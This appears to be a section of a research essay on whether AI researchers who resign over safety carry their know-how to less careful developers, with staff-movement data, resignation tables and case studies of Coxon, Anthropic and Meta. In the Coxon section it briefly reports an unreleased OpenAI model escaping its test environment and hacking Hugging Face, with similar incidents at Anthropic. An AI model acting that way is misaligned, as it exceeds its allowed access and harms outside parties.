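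Some people may join a careless developer to improve it. Among the AI professionals surveyed by Aiken and colleagues, those who felt positive about military projects considered the chance to influence the Defense Department a strong reason to take part. In the second Zurich experiment, however, honest participants avoided the harmful job even though they could have limited the damage, which suggests that this motive is weaker than the wish to stay away.

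Across the harmful job and its charitable counterpart, honest workers gave up 0.2 francs for a better result 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those who had lied. So someone who resigns over safety and then joins a careless developer would probably push harder for safety than another recruit. But even the honest workers usually kept the money, and an employee who delays a product launch over safety could lose much more, such as a promotion or the job.

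## Where AI researchers who left over safety went

AI researchers' job moves are a more direct test of the reply than laboratory experiments and wage records. Two firms have tracked thousands of moves among AI developers, but neither recorded why people moved. For that, we have to rely on the much smaller number of people who publicly explained why they resigned.

### How AI staff move in general

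SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic ranks first in the AI Safety Index, so in both cases engineers tended to move to the more careful developer, which is what we would expect if the reply to the objection is right.

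But Anthropic was gaining staff from nearly everywhere. Zeki Data, a British company that analyzes the market for technical staff, calculated that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). So Anthropic's 8-to-1 ratio of gains to losses with OpenAI is lower than its overall ratio. The comparison is loose, because the two ratios come from different firms and cover different periods and jobs, and because many of Anthropic's recruits presumably came from universities, to which few of its staff return. Still, a company that hires quickly and loses hardly anyone will gain people from almost every rival, whatever its safety record.

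Company size may also affect these ratios. Suppose one developer has 3,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and every engineer has the same 2 percent chance of switching to the other company. Sixty people would then leave the larger company for the smaller one and 20 would go the other way, a ratio of 3 to 1 caused only by the difference in size. If SignalFire did not adjust for size, this difference explains some of its 8 to 1 and 11 to 1 ratios.

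SignalFire did not offer safety as an explanation. It credited Anthropic's flexible working, the freedom it gives researchers and the popularity of its Claude models with programmers, and thought many of DeepMind's long-serving staff were ready for a change. It left xAI and DeepSeek out of its comparison of AI companies because they were too new, so its figures provide little evidence of how many people joined two of the three developers with the lowest grades in the Index. Its next report, SignalFire (2026), covered which jobs AI companies were filling and did not update the ratios.

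The company Zeki has more recent figures, based on public information from August 2026 about 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

These figures let us check the formula's assumption that an ordinary mover has a 50 percent chance of joining a less careful developer. Of the people who left DeepMind, 39 percent joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which both rank above it in the Index, and 21 percent joined Meta, which ranks well below it. The other 40 percent went to start-ups, other technology companies and elsewhere. If none of that 40 percent joined a less careful developer, the ordinary mover's chance is 21 percent, and if all of them did, it is 61 percent. If we put these chances into the formula, along with a 39 percent chance of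 joining a careful developer, and keep its other numbers the same, less careful rivals gain between 1.1 and 2.7 days from each move. The formula's original result of 2.24 days is toward the top of that range, so it may exaggerate the difference between ordinary movers and leavers.

People had many reasons to leave DeepMind that were unrelated to safety. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Some had joined to do open-ended science but ended up building products. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some papers.

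Expected share sales could attract even people who were already rich. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic within a day of that. Fortune (2026) noted that Google had probably paid both extremely well, but that the coming share sales could make them far richer. Dario Amodei has worried that recruits are joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. People who joined the most careful developer for its shares might leave it for a better offer.

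### Which resignations count

Many departures that newspapers describe as safety-related aren't safety-motivated resignations. For example, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to CNN, the company accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denied.

Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in February 2026, soon after the company's Grok chatbot caused an outcry by producing sexual images of real people. They posted friendly farewells and did not blame the company, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Some people give up safety work without changing employers. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of the OpenAI team responsible for catastrophic risks and became an "intern" on a healthcare team there, the newsletter Obsolete reported in 2025.

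The first table lists eight people whose resignations do meet the definition, some more clearly than others.

| Leaver | Source developer and work | Reason given | First destination | Later moves or latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (2023) | Google, neural-network research | Wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI | Left the industry | Warns the public about AI |
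| William Saunders (2024) | OpenAI, safety research | Did not want to work for the "Titanic of AI" | Not confirmed | Testified to the US Senate in 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) | OpenAI, governance research | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Independent research | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit |
| Jan Leike (2024) | OpenAI, co-head of long-term safety research | Safety had come second to "shiny products" | Anthropic | No later move known |
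| Steven Adler (2024) | OpenAI, safety research and product safety | Considered the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" | Independent research and writing | No later move known |
| Zoë Hitzig (2026) | OpenAI, research | Feared that advertising would lead ChatGPT to manipulate users | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Joe Benton (2026) | Anthropic, safety research | Companies were racing to build machines that humanity might not survive | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
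| Jacob Coxon (2026) | Anthropic, training of new models | Companies were "gambling with our lives" | Left the industry | Speaks in public for limits on AI |

Leike is the clearest case of someone who moved to a more careful developer to do the same work. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until he resigned in May 2024. He joined Anthropic the same month, saying he would "continue the superalignment mission", Lazzaro reported. The two companies are close in the 2026 Index and had the same letter grade in the previous edition, so Anthropic is only somewhat more careful than OpenAI.

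It is less clear whether some of the others left over safety. In the post announcing his departure, Adler wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*), which is close to saying that he left because of it, but not quite the same. Hitzig objected to advertising in a chatbot to which people had confided their medical fears and religious beliefs. That objection concerns a risk from AI, but someone who cares only about losing control of the technology would not count Hitzig's resignation. Hinton was 75, praised Google's conduct when he left, and was worried about the technology more than about his employer.

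The second table lists seven departures that people often describe as safety-motivated, though the evidence for this is weaker. Coxon is in both tables because he changed employers twice.

| Person | Source developer and work | Why the motive is unclear | First destination | Later moves or latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that founded Anthropic (2020–21) | OpenAI, research and policy | The safety motive comes mainly from later press reports | Founded Anthropic | Dario Amodei still leads it |
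| Ilya Sutskever (2024) | OpenAI, chief scientist | Has not publicly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety | Founded Safe Superintelligence | Became its chief executive in 2025 |
| John Schulman (2024) | OpenAI, co-founder and head of alignment | Wanted to concentrate on alignment but did not blame OpenAI | Anthropic | Joined Thinking Machines in February 2025 |
| Miles Brundage (2024) | OpenAI, policy advice | Cited limits on what he could publish | Independent policy research | Founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits |
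| Lilian Weng (2024) | OpenAI, head of safety | Gave no safety reason | Co-founded Thinking Machines | Left in 2026, reportedly for OpenAI |
| Mrinank Sharma (2026) | Anthropic, safeguards research | Warned of a world "in peril" but did not say why he was leaving | Planned to study poetry | Not confirmed |
| Jacob Coxon (2026) | OpenAI, training of new models | Explained the move in safety terms only later | Anthropic | Left the industry |

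Brundage could reasonably go in either table. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but Obsolete mentions only the limits on publishing among his reasons for leaving. If OpenAI was stopping him from writing about its risks, the limits on publishing were arguably part of how it handled those risks.

The reports agree that Anthropic's founders had safety concerns about OpenAI but differ on the details. Lazzaro wrote that they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that they complained OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards.

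### Counting the destinations

The next table counts the first destinations in both lists. A founder of a new company counts under "new developer", whatever that company's later safety record.

| First destination | Clear cases | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| More careful developer | 1 | 2 |
| Less careful developer | 0 | 0 |
| New developer | 0 | 3 |
| Independent research or policy work | 2 | 1 |
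| Out of the field | 2 | 1 |
| Not confirmed | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |

Nobody with a known destination went straight to an established developer that ranks below the one they left. This supports the reply, but only five of the clear cases have a known destination, few enough that all five could have avoided less careful developers by chance. If each had a 50 percent chance of joining one, as the formula assumes for ordinary movers, there is about a 3 percent chance that none would. With a 33 percent chance each, the figure suggested by the Zurich experiments, that rises to 13 percent. With a 21 percent chance each, the lowest figure for people leaving DeepMind, it rises to 31 percent.

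Given this record, people who left over safety probably don't choose employers the way the formula's ordinary movers do. But the record can't show whether their chance of joining a less careful developer is 10 percent, as the formula assumes, or two or three times that. If all three people whose destinations are unconfirmed joined less careful developers, then three of the eight who left did so.

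The clear cases also suggest that leavers join other developers less often than the formula assumes. The formula uses a 55 percent chance that a leaver joins another frontier developer, but only one of the five, Leike, did so. If one in five joined a careful developer and none joined a less careful one, less careful rivals would gain only 0.12 days from each resignation, all through onward leakage.

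The unclear cases are less reassuring, because three of the seven led to a new developer. The Index does not grade Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, so we can't say whether their founders moved to a more or less careful company. OpenAI reportedly offered staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million, along with $20 million or more in extra shares, to keep them from joining Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence, according to Nolan's article on Anthropic's recruiting. A founder can also take many people along. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had hired 20 of its staff for Thinking Machines before she announced the company. Those 20 people do not appear in the count, and most of them probably left for reasons other than safety.

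In five of the eight clear cases, the person who left did safety or governance research, and their know-how would probably help a rival with safety more than with speed. Only Coxon was training new frontier models when he resigned.

All eight left Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, the three developers at the top of the Index. No one on the list left xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer. Perhaps people who worry about AI seldom join those companies, or find it harder to speak out when they leave. The list therefore has no example of a safety-motivated resignation that slowed one of the least careful developers, where a vacancy would do the most good.

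### Jacob Coxon's two departures

Coxon made two moves in 2026, and both are useful tests of the reply. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month program for researchers new to AI, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile that draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. He specialized in pretraining, the kind of know-how the objection is about. A former colleague described the work as "building the brain". During pretraining, a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before other staff train it to behave in particular ways.

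In May 2026 Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) also reported that he considered it the more cautious of the two. If that was his main reason, he did what the reply predicts and took nearly three years of pretraining experience at OpenAI to a developer with a better grade. But he seems to have given this explanation only after leaving both companies, and Anthropic was attracting OpenAI's staff for many other reasons.

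Coxon changed his mind about Anthropic within months. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported similar incidents with its own models. In late August, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, revealed that the Hugging Face episode was worse than people had thought. Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided against it. "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race," he said. Many of the honest participants in the second Zurich experiment made a similar choice.

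Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after four months. Staff there must stay six months before any shares vest, so he left with none, as he told Axios' *Scoop*. He kept his OpenAI shares, which may have made it easier to give up a salary. They also leave him with a financial interest in one of the companies he criticizes.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully understood what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

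Coxon had skills that every competitor wanted, but he left the industry. Any other frontier job would have taken him to a company ranked below Anthropic. Someone who has decided that even the most careful developer is too dangerous has little reason to join a less careful one. The people most likely to move to a lower-ranked company are those who leave Anthropic over something specific to it, such as its military work or a quarrel with a manager, and who still think that somebody ought to build frontier models.

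Coxon has since taken his concerns to politicians and the public. A week after Coxon's resignation, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he would appear at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. He was also due to testify at a New York City Council hearing in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Public statements can pass knowledge to any developer, but a warning about extinction contains hardly anything that would help a competitor train a model, and Coxon has said that he only repeats in public what researchers already tell each other in private.

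By December 2026 he had been out of the industry for only three months, too short a time to tell whether he had left for good.

### Lilian Weng and the problem of later moves

Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI and sat on the committee that advised its board on safety and security. She left in November 2024, during a year in which Obsolete reported an "exodus" of leaders and safety staff. When she announced her departure, she said that after seven years she was ready for something new, and she did not criticize the company. By the definition used here, she is a mover, although her job was safety.

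She then co-founded Thinking Machines with Murati. In July 2026 she announced that she was leaving because being a founder was damaging her health and she wanted a more focused role. Days later The Information, a technology news site, reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to Axios. Two months later Coxon quit, giving the race toward "self-improving superintelligence" as his reason.

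A count of first destinations lists Weng as the founder of a new company. Twenty months later she was reportedly returning to the developer she had left, a move that a count ending in 2025 would miss. Her new job is reportedly on AI self-improvement, which some leavers consider the most dangerous work of all. It is unclear from the report how much of the job concerns safety, and someone with her background might well be hired to make self-improvement less dangerous.

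John Schulman moved a second time even sooner. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, which looked like a move to a more careful developer, and joined Thinking Machines about six months later. Weng was the fourth of that company's founders to leave within a year, so a new developer may soon lose the know-how that researchers bring to it.

In an invented example, 10 percent of leavers go straight to a less careful developer and 45 percent to a careful one, as in the formula. Each leaver at a careful developer then has a 10 percent chance every year of moving to a less careful one. After three years, 27 percent of them will have done so, which is about 12 percent of all leavers. A count of first destinations would therefore miss more than half of the leavers who ended up at less careful developers.

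The delay makes these later moves less harmful, though. If the value of what a person knows halves every six months, a saving of four days shrinks to about 0.4 days after 20 months. General skill lasts longer. The person will also have learned new things at the second employer, but that knowledge has little to do with the original resignation. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to Meta in 2029 would mostly be taking Anthropic's know-how from 2029.

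Later moves can also make the record look more favorable to the reply. Coxon first took his know-how to another frontier developer, then left the industry.

### The people nobody counts

The list of leavers includes only people who spoke out and drew journalists' attention, so it omits many others. Nolan's article on Adler reported that, according to Kokotajlo in August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Only a few of them publicly explained why.

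Safety researchers disagree about how many people have quit in protest. In an online debate in early 2025, one participant thought only one or two safety staff had left a leading company to protest against poor safety policies. Another counted about six who had criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A third had talked to many people who left because their company was not cautious enough, and said most had never criticized it publicly. According to this participant, they had mainly found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

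These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the participants were counting different things. A person can leave because a company is reckless without meaning to protest, or can leave for another reason and still criticize the company when leaving. One former OpenAI employee in the debate said that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies were not. Whether that resignation counts as safety-motivated depends on what the leaders had done to lose the employee's trust.

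Money and contracts also keep people quiet. OpenAI used to make departing employees sign strict non-disparagement agreements, which gave them a good reason to say nothing when they left. Lazzaro listed these agreements among the scandals that had damaged trust in the company by May 2024.

The missing people probably differ from those on the list in ways that make the reply look stronger than it is. People who want another job at an AI company have a reason not to criticize their last one, since the next employer may fear the same treatment, while people who are leaving the industry or plan to campaign for regulation have much less to lose. A list of people who spoke out will therefore contain too many who left the field and too few who took another job in it. People willing to criticize a powerful company publicly also tend to have stronger convictions, which should make them pickier about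 where they work next.

This bias doesn't necessarily mean that people who leave quietly join careless developers. The engineers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic may include many who chose the more careful company without saying why. If Leike had kept quiet, he would look like anyone else who changed companies in SignalFire's data. But the data can't separate these people from those who moved for the shares, and nobody seems to have surveyed former staff of frontier developers about why they left and where they went.

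If most people who leave over safety do so quietly, where they go matters more than anything in the public record. Suppose four people leave quietly for each one who speaks out, none of the outspoken ones join a less careful developer, and a quarter of the quiet ones do. The overall chance that someone who leaves over safety joins a less careful developer is then 20 percent. If the formula's other numbers stay the same, less careful rivals gain about 1.1 days from each resignation, the same as from an ordinary mover at the low end of the range for people leaving DeepMind.

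## What two AI developers gained from other developers' staff

Counting where departing staff go gives every move the same weight, but a few people who leave together and start a company can change an industry more than dozens of separate job moves. Anthropic is an example, since its founders left OpenAI as a group and, by most accounts, over safety. Meta, which was falling behind in 2025, hired dozens of its rivals' researchers within a few months. Those researchers did not leave over safety, but their moves are the best available test of how much hiring rivals' staff can help a developer catch up.

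### The team that left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, as Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The group included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research; Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy; and Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Several had worked on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Brown was the GPT-3 paper's first author and Dario Amodei was its last, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

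*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had ten authors, five of whom also went to Anthropic. The paper showed that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as developers add parameters, data and computing power (compute). When neither data nor model size limits performance, the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute, so ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. The pattern was so regular that a company could train a few small models, predict how a far larger one would perform and decide whether to pay for it.

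Anyone could read both papers, but the founders had an advantage because they had worked together on a successful training run of this kind. Groysberg and colleagues found that bank analysts who changed employers with their teammates kept up their performance, and a research group that leaves together should benefit in the same way.

Anthropic caught up quickly, with little money by today's standards. It announced in May 2021 that it had raised its first $124 million, and by December it had published experiments on a 52-billion-parameter model. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, a little over a year after the company started. OpenAI's best public models at that point were improved versions of GPT-3, so Anthropic's model was probably close to their level.

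The founders' know-how may have saved less time than this suggests, because other companies matched GPT-3 without them. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released a 178-billion-parameter model in August 2021, about 15 months after the GPT-3 paper. Some of the founders' know-how also turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times as much compute to make its model about 5.4 times as large and increase its training data by a much smaller factor. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and data should each grow by about 3.2 times. They published the result, so Anthropic could correct its methods without hiring anyone.

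By late 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, the company its founders left. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that Anthropic model first of 74, with a score of 65. What a few people learned at OpenAI before 2021 helps explain how a start-up came close enough to the frontier to attract the staff, chips and money it needed to stay there, but it can explain hardly any of Anthropic's lead.

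### Whether Anthropic sped up its rivals

The best-known evidence that Anthropic hurried a competitor concerns ChatGPT. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early that year, but in mid-November 2022 its leaders told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model instead. Some of them feared that a rival would release its own chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. In November 2023, The Atlantic reported rumors inside OpenAI that the rival was Anthropic.

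Anthropic did have a chatbot, but according to *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company used the first Claude for safety research and released it only after other companies' public models had narrowed the gap. OpenAI therefore seems to have rushed because of a product that Anthropic had decided not to sell. A careful developer may not prevent a race by holding back a product if its rivals know or guess what it has built.

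OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. If it would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, the change of plan brought its first popular chatbot forward by 104 days. If fear of Anthropic accounts for a third of that, the effect would have been about 35 days, almost nine times the four days the formula assumes one recruit saves.

But OpenAI had already built the model behind ChatGPT, so launching it earlier didn't necessarily mean faster research. The launch sped up the field mainly because other companies reacted to its success. Google rushed out a competing product, and Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI. They would presumably have done much the same a few months later if GPT-4 had come first, so the earlier launch probably advanced the technology by less than 35 days in the long run.

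Competition continued after that launch. In a forum discussion, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, one participant thought that Anthropic did shorten them "at least a little", though not by much. The participant argued that even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk has ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as fixing bugs and security holes, but is more willing to skip that work when a serious competitor might release first. Each such competitor matters because few companies are close enough to the frontier to put this pressure on OpenAI.

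For years it was unclear how hard Anthropic meant to push AI capabilities. Many people who followed AI safety believed it had promised to stay behind the frontier, and they argued about whether Claude 3, released in March 2024, broke that promise. Others thought it had said only that it would stay near the frontier without advancing it. In a 2023 fundraising document quoted by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The company may have meant to outpace newcomers while keeping level with OpenAI, but even that would have given OpenAI a reason to hurry.

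Anthropic's effect also depends on what its founders would otherwise have done. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would have applied their skills to OpenAI's models, which might have improved faster for a while. OpenAI would also have had a longer lead over Google and less reason to rush. Nobody can observe that alternative, so estimates of Anthropic's effect rely heavily on judgment.

### A former employee's case against Anthropic

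In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) makes the most detailed recent argument that Anthropic accelerated the AI race. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh resigned around the end of August 2026, partly out of doubt that Anthropic's existence had made the world better, and published the letter on November 26.

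Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world, and the letter does not accuse anyone of bad faith. But anyone who believes Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, and can then justify giving up a safety measure that would slow it down. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took for Anthropic to make a decision that put it at risk of falling behind.

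In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh also says competition led Anthropic to give up safety policies, including its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions and its plan to stop offering "zero data retention", under which a company keeps no record of what its business customers do with a model.

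Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese companies, which copied its models through distillation. In the letter, Zarkesh worries more about another effect. If Anthropic justifies its speed by distrusting its competitors, it has an incentive to keep distrusting them, because a more favorable view of OpenAI would weaken the case for racing it. That makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Zarkesh admits to having reasoned the same way and to recognizing the full extent of it only after leaving.

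Zarkesh can speak with authority about attitudes inside Anthropic. The letter is weaker evidence about the effect on other companies. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other developers, in AI safety and in the media, but saw that effect mainly from outside. The letter gives no estimate of how many months the race was sped up by. The argument about distillation also depends on what Chinese developers would have done without Claude, since they could have copied more from OpenAI's models.

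### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

Anthropic argues in its defense that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that a careful company can influence the others only if it builds models good enough to compete. It says such a company can show that developers can take precautions and still compete, hire safety researchers who need access to the best models, and speak to governments from experience. In a policy paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic also argues for a long lead over China. It urges the US government to restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips and disrupt their distillation of American models, so that democracies avoid a close race. This resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions and stay ahead.

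There is some evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's precautions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a safety framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so the next May. The later frameworks from Meta and xAI are weaker evidence of copying. Both companies were among sixteen that promised at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such documents, and they did so around the agreed deadline in February 2025.

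The copying is less impressive if the precautions do not last. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central pledge never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to Fortune (2026), Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors went on "wouldn't actually help anyone". He may be right, but the pledge was meant for exactly that situation, and every other developer could give the same reason.

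The more recent record is better. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large pretraining run, moving many capabilities researchers to safety work, and bringing outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI has since published figures on how its base models improved from one generation to the next, which is among the industry's most closely guarded information. Zarkesh sees this as a conciliatory gesture that could help companies agree on a pace, but notes that OpenAI may expect such a measure to favor itself. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's delay will slow other developers.

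As a rough guide, Gan's model of the race implies that the defense has to show Anthropic contributed about three weeks of safety progress that nobody else would have made for every month by which it shortened the race. Anthropic's published safety research might well meet that standard if the company shortened the race by only a few weeks, but that is much harder to believe if it was a year.

Neither side can put reliable numbers on this, but Anthropic's case shows that people who leave can speed up the field even if none of them joins a less careful developer. Its founders set out to be more careful than the company they left, and by the usual rankings they succeeded. They still added a strong competitor and very probably sped up at least one rival.

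### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta had plenty of chips and money in the spring of 2025, but its models were falling behind. Its April release, Llama 4, disappointed almost everyone, and Meta later admitted that it had used special unreleased versions to raise its published test scores. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then offered rivals' researchers pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

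A memo from Zuckerberg at the end of June named 11 recruits. Ten came from the three developers that now top the AI Safety Index: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that by August Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers and paused recruitment. The recruits moved from more careful developers to a less careful one, as in the objection, but they did so for money, computing power and a fresh start.

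Wired reported in August 2025 that at least three researchers had already resigned from Meta's new unit, two of whom returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October, and in November its longtime chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced that he would leave to found a company. Groysberg and colleagues found that a bank's existing group often did worse after a star arrived, and this may have happened to some extent at Meta.

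The first result was Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 89.5 percent on a test of doctorate-level science questions, while the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.7 and 94.3 percent. It beat all of them on a difficult health test. Meta admitted that it was still behind in coding and long autonomous tasks. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on a coding leaderboard. By September, a third update ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

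Meta released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full on October 12. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On paper they were level with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026). Independent test results were less favorable. Artificial Analysis changed its index at the end of October, replacing several tests with harder ones and basing 60 percent of the score on questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance. The table gives scores on the new version from when it was introduced and from November.

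| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 |

Muse Wonder's score of 44 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). It is 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2 and 11 below the OpenAI model that Muse Wonder was supposed to match. Muse Wonder Full is better, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked directly below the top Anthropic and OpenAI models when the new index launched, so Meta's best model can't have scored above 50. Scores from before the index changed, such as Muse Spark 1.3's 62, can't be compared with these.

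In about a year and a half, Meta recovered from an embarrassing failure to a position just behind the three leaders.

### How much of Meta's recovery came from its recruits

Meta hired people and bought computing power at the same time, so the scores alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers and trained Muse Wonder at one that draws about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the Wonder models "much larger" than Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the Wonder models' better results on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models. Much of the progress between April and October 2026 therefore came from scale.

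Muse Spark is better evidence about the recruits, because Meta deliberately kept it small. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months and can now reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. That gain has to come from better methods and data rather than more chips, because it is a gain in capability per unit of compute.

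Meta would have made some of the gain anyway, because methods improve everywhere. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an average developer would have cut its needs to about a third over the 12 months between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Meta's cut to a tenth would have taken an average developer nearly 27 months, so Meta gained about 14 and a half months. If all of that came from 50 recruits, each saved Meta about nine days on average.

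This is the closest thing to a measurement of g in the AI industry, but it is very rough. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a saving of 3 to 21 days per recruit. Meta chose the comparison itself, and Llama 4 Maverick may have been an easy model to improve on. The calculation also attributes the whole improvement to the recruits, although Meta's existing staff did part of the work. On the other hand, it covers only pretraining, and several of the best-known recruits were experts in post-training. The four days assumed in the formula are at least of the right order of magnitude.

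The recruits' specialties also fit what Meta went on to build. Several had helped to create OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and Muse Spark was Meta's first model of that kind. But in January 2025, three months before Llama 4 came out, DeepSeek had published a detailed account of how to train such a model. Meta evidently could not use that account to build a competitive model in three months with the staff it had, which suggests that the recruits' practical experience was worth more to Meta than any confidential result.

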